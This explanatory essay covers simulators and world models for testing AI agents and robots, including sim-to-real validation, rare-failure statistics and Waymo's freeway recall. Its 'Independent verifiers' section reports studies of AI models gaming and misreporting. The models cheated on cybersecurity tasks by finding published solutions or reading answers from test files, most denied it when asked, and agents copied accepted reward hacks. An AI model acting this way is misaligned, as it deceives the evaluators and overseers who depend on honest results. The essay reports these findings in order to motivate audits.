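In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues started simulated rollouts from recorded real states and ran each for only a few steps. On a four-legged walking task, their agent learned as much from 300,000 real steps as a standard method without a world model learned from 3 million. The "real" environment was itself a physics engine, so the result doesn't show how the method copes with physical problems such as a worn gripper. Starting from real search results similarly helped in the simulated WebShop. But short rollouts need a supply of real states, and they can't reveal consequences that appear only after the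 simulation stops, so the agent has to rely on a separate estimate of what follows.

An *ensemble* is a group of models, typically trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. Developers can subtract the disagreement u from the reward,

r_cautious = r − λu,

where λ determines how cautious the agent should be. An ordinary grasp might earn 10 points with a disagreement of 0.1, and a grasp that exploits a flaw might earn 14 points with a disagreement of 1. If λ is 5, the ordinary grasp scores 9.5 and the exploit only 9, so the agent prefers the ordinary one.

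A stricter method, MOReL, ends the simulated rollout as soon as the agent reaches a transition where the models' predictions are too uncertain. Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for learning from stored data, and it matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that it also has strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

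These methods depend on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. Five networks trained on the same videos may all make the same wrong guess about a carton's weight, and the agent then receives no penalty for relying on it. Pessimism also discourages an agent from trying new methods that would have worked. Some algorithms therefore do the opposite when choosing real experiments and seek out uncertain states, where new data are most useful. Developers can combine the two approaches by collecting data in unfamiliar states but using only policies that stay in familiar ones.

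Another option is to correct the simulator where policies exploit it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator against policies that expose its largest errors, instead of minimising its average error on recorded data. It argues that better mathematics can't tighten the simulation lemma much further, so improvement requires changing what the simulator learns. *RENEW* (2026) uses preference judgements to repair a world model that an agent has exploited. Both approaches address the weakness of random testing, but they still need real data or judgements to show which predictions were wrong.

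### Independent verifiers

Checking how an agent reached its result can greatly change its score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not warned against cheating, they passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent if passes obtained by cheating are excluded. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from the test system's files. A verifier that checked only the submitted answer would have rewarded both kinds of cheating.

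The strictest warning, which listed the forbidden actions and said that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system, so a check designed to catch web searches could miss it.

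Asking an agent whether it cheated does not replace an audit. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Audits can also miss much of the cheating. According to Kouremetis, earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from a similar benchmark and in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The models and methods differed, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from more cheating and how much from closer inspection.

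Agents may also copy a cheat they have seen even after it is rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they saw anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated if it had been accepted, and 34 per cent if an AI reviewer had rejected it.

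The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a different task with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work. These agents learned from what they read, not through reinforcement, so the figures can't be used to predict how fast a cheat would spread during training. But they suggest that developers who run many agents in one simulator should remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as withhold the reward.

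## How much real-world testing remains

Developers can't tell how far to trust a simulator until they compare it with reality, so every simulator needs some real trials. How many depends on what they want to know. A few hundred trials may be enough to rank some robot policies, but showing that a driverless car rarely causes deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Comparing the two worlds

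To validate a simulator, developers run the same policies in simulation and in reality, under conditions matched as closely as possible, and compare the scores. *PolaRiS* (2025) used six real scenes for a robot arm, with a simulated copy of each, and ran every policy 20 times in each real scene. With only 20 trials, a policy that succeeds half the time can easily score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent by chance.

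The usual measure of agreement is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between simulated and real success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it is unstable when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the policies:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of policies and d_i is the difference between policy i's simulated and real ranks. But it treats a harmless mistake like a serious one. Suppose three policies put the cup on the shelf in 80, 75 and 40 per cent of real attempts. The rank correlation is 0.5 if the simulator swaps the best two, and also 0.5 if it swaps the worst two, although a developer would hardly mind confusing 80 with 75.

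NVIDIA therefore also reports the *mean maximum rank violation* for SimFoundry. For each policy, this metric takes the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These gaps are then averaged over all the policies. Swapping the best two policies gives (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points, while swapping the worst two gives (0 + 35 + 35)/3, or 23.3 points.

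Recent simulators rank policies in nearly the same order as real-world tests do. *RoboWorld* (2026) reran the public RoboArena tests of eight policies in a video world model and reports a rank correlation of 0.970, about what you would get by swapping two neighbors in the ranking. This took 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip, and the agreement improved as the number of simulated trials grew. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an ordinary correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of policy on three tasks. Other checks cover much less. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared three policies on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate, because real copies of its scenes are hard to build. Two policies succeeded in both the simulator and the real world, and the third failed in both.

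A simulator can also get a high correlation by making easy distinctions. *H2RBench* (2026) tests only four methods on each task, too few for a stable ranking, so it calculates one correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are much harder than others, a simulator can score well just by predicting which tasks are harder, even if it ranks the methods badly.

In a Princeton experiment reported in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm put toy kitchen items into a box from four starting positions. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59 across all four positions, but −0.05 without the fourth. That position was harder both in simulation and in reality, and the simulator apparently predicted little beyond that position's difficulty. Developers therefore need to repeat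 the comparison for new objects, rooms and policies before relying on the simulator for them.

Developers need to repeat real-world tests over time because grippers wear down, shops change their software and customers learn new habits. A simple precaution is to run a few matched trials every week, with the same tasks in the simulator and the real world. If real scores used to be 15 points below simulated ones and are now 25 points below, the simulator needs new data.

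### Combining real and simulated trials

A simulator that is wrong on average can still reduce the number of real trials, provided that developers correct it. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated attempts. The developers set up 50 further attempts in both worlds, and the robot succeeds in 78 per cent of the simulated ones and 62 per cent of the real ones. The corrected estimate is

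80 + (62 − 78) = 64 per cent.

The correction removes the simulator's bias but relies on only 50 pairs. If the simulated robot usually fails on the same attempts as the real one, the difference between their results varies little from pair to pair, so 50 pairs are enough to estimate it quite precisely. The simulation adds nothing to the estimate if the two robots' failures are unrelated.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the saving as a formula. They multiply the simulated scores by whichever factor makes the estimate most precise. With n matched pairs and k extra simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is

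(σ²/n) · [1 − r² · k/(k + n)],

where σ² is the variance of the real results and r the correlation between real and simulated results. Without a simulator it would be σ²/n. When simulation is nearly free, k can be enormous, and the bracket shrinks to 1 − r². That is the share of the original real trials that the developers still need.

| Correlation r | Real trials still needed (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
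| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

RoboWorld's figure does not belong in this formula, because its correlation compares the averages of different policies, whereas r here compares individual trials of one policy. A simulator can rank eight policies perfectly without being able to predict which of a policy's attempts will fail. Predicting single attempts is much harder, partly because a real robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position.

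The best result so far comes from driving. Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. They combined 138 real episodes, a simulated copy of each, and 781 more simulated episodes. The resulting average was as precise as one from 807 real episodes. With a perfect simulator, it would have matched 919, the 138 real episodes plus the 781 additional simulated ones. However, the simulator reconstructed drives by the same policy it then tested, which makes the 0.995 correlation between simulated and real measurements less surprising. A new policy that took different routes might well be harder to predict.

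The same method did not reduce the number of real tests needed for a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 real trials to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the resulting precision without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests. But the 50 training trials no longer counted towards the estimate, so its variance fell by only about 6 per cent, and about 6 per cent more real tests would have done as well.

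Robot arms fall in between. Badithela and colleagues tested one policy on 60 real objects and up to 700 simulated ones. The simulator saved a little over 25 per cent of the real trials when the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and a little over 20 per cent when it was 0.59. The formula would allow savings of 52 and 35 per cent. Their method saves less because it guarantees valid error margins even for small samples and doesn't rescale the simulated scores. Roughly three quarters of the real trials were still needed, even with a carefully built simulated copy of the robot, table and cameras.

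### Failures that almost never happen

These methods estimate averages, which Luo and colleagues caution may miss what matters for safety. If a car has a serious failure once in a million miles, 138 real episodes will almost certainly contain none, so they can't show whether the simulator predicts such failures.

The *rule of three* gives the amount of real testing needed without a simulator. If the chance of a failure is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

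(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a car has a small probability p of failing in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles, developers therefore need about 3 million miles without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. All these figures assume that the software doesn't change during testing.

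A simulator can help by making rare situations common. Engineers can have a child run into the road 10,000 times in an afternoon and count how often the car stops. The overall failure rate is then

Σ (how often a situation occurs) × (chance of failing in it).

The simulator estimates the chance of failing in each situation, but only data from real roads can show how often each situation occurs. The estimate of total risk also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however dangerous it is.

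### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars have the longest record of combining simulation with real tests. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By February 2026, its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver and, by the company's account, billions of miles in simulation.

A common kind of driving simulator replays recorded trips. Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's sensor data and let new software drive through it. In the simplest version, the other vehicles repeat what they did in the recording, so if the new software brakes earlier, the car behind may hit it. In more elaborate versions, the other drivers react. The simulated camera images also become unreliable when the car strays too far from its original route, because its cameras never recorded what was there.

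Waymo (2026) describes a learned world model that fills in the missing views. The company started with Genie 3, an earlier version of Google's world generator, which had learned from an extremely varied collection of videos. It then trained the model to produce the readings of the car's own sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

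- They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.
- They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users.
- They can describe a time of day, a type of weather or an entire scene in words.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. The company's description doesn't include any measurement of how closely the simulated sensors or drivers match real ones.

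Waymo's figures, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer of MIT points out that the cars and software keep changing, which means many of those miles were driven by earlier versions.

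On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to stop freeway rides, make corrections and gradually resume from late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. Cars still entered closed lanes after the corrections, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In response, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, and kept them off freeways as an interim remedy.

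None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed the 82 per cent figure. The figure also can't show how much simulation contributed to safety, because Waymo's cars also benefit from years of real driving and from remote staff who help when a car has trouble. Nobody has compared Waymo's cars with similar cars whose developers didn't use a simulator.

It is just as hard to say what the simulator missed. Waymo's published examples don't include a construction closure, but they don't cover everything the company simulates. The software may never have practised with closures like these, may have practised with ones that were too easy to recognise, or may have failed in simulation in ways that Waymo's tests didn't count. Even with billions of simulated miles and a known problem to fix, Waymo put cars back on freeways before they could handle closed lanes reliably.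 Floods are a similar case. Waymo's examples from February include a flooded street, and Rivers mentions a flood-related recall later in the year. Generating a flood in a simulator doesn't guarantee that the car will respond correctly to a real one.

### What 96 per cent means in a factory

Factories are easier to test in than freeways because the same few actions recur all day. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial of it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot from Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. One Google model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

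Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. A 96 per cent success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, in which case the true rate could be as low as 80 per cent, or 960 in 1,000, in which case it is almost certainly above 94. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of additional training. The 96 per cent result also applies to only one task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, lists success rates of 93 per cent for closing a toolbox, 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52 per cent for sweeping litter into a dustpan.

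Whether 96 per cent is enough depends on what happens after a failure. A robot that picks one bracket a minute makes 480 picks in an eight-hour shift and fails about 19 times. If it detects each failed grasp and its second attempts succeed as often as its first, it fails both attempts less than once per shift on average. But if it puts the wrong bracket into a container without detecting the error, somebody further down the line has to catch the mistake, or the bracket may end up in the wrong car.

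Suppose the factory will tolerate one unnoticed error in 10,000 picks. By the rule of three, the robot would have to make 30,000 picks without such an error, which would take a single robot more than 62 shifts. Ten robots could do it in a little over six, and the picks would be useful work if a person checked the containers during the trial. A long trial on the real line is therefore practical for this job, and a simulator would mainly help prepare the robot beforehand.

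### Making real tests cheaper

Once simulation is fast, real tests take up most of the remaining time. If a share f of the testing time can't be simulated and the simulator speeds up the rest by a factor s, the total speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If a tenth of the testing can't be simulated, the overall speedup can never exceed 10, however fast the simulator is. Suppose a test program takes 100 days, ten of which require real-world testing. A simulator 100 times as fast as reality reduces the other 90 days to 0.9, for a total of 10.9. Making the simulator ten times faster would save less than another day, while running the real-world tests on ten robots in parallel would save nine days.

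Such robot fleets are starting to appear. Badithela and colleagues describe AutoEval, which uses trained models to record each result and reset the scene. RoboArena spreads the work across a network of laboratories, each of which compares two policies side by side. This matters because differences in robots, rooms and procedures make results from separate institutions hard to reproduce, as *X2Real* (2026) notes. But automation brings back the problem of the judge, because a robot that resets its own table also has to recognise when a cup it has put back is cracked.

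Automated laboratories face the same difficulty. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists then disputed many of these successes because the software had misidentified products from their X-ray measurements. The robots could run experiments around the clock, but experts still had to check the results. Automation also can't speed up an experiment that is slow in itself, just as adding patients doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial.

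The other way to make real tests cheap is to deploy the agent in stages, so that customers pay for the testing. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and its mileage since February suggests that its fleet drives about 3 million miles a week. It carried passengers on ordinary streets for years before offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Since the ban, it has gone back to testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

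The rule of three also shows how quickly the stages can grow. A pilot of 1,000 trips without a failure only rules out failure rates above 0.3 per cent. If the company then ran 500,000 trips a week, it could have up to 1,500 failures in the first week without contradicting the pilot. With 5,000 trips, it would risk about 15 failures and learn much more before the next step. Growing in stages works as long as somebody notices the failures and each one does limited harm. An order agent that sends a refund to the wrong card meets those conditions if the company checks its accounts. A drug with a fatal side effect doesn't, because the harm is too great, and a currency reform can't be tried on a few people first.

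Cheap real tests could therefore replace much of the simulation for tasks that are short, harmless and easy to reset, such as sorting brackets. They can't provide safe practice with a tornado or a child running into the road. Real tests would also improve simulators, since each real trial can be compared with a matching simulated one. Badithela and colleagues suggest running more of the real trials in conditions where simulation and reality differ most.
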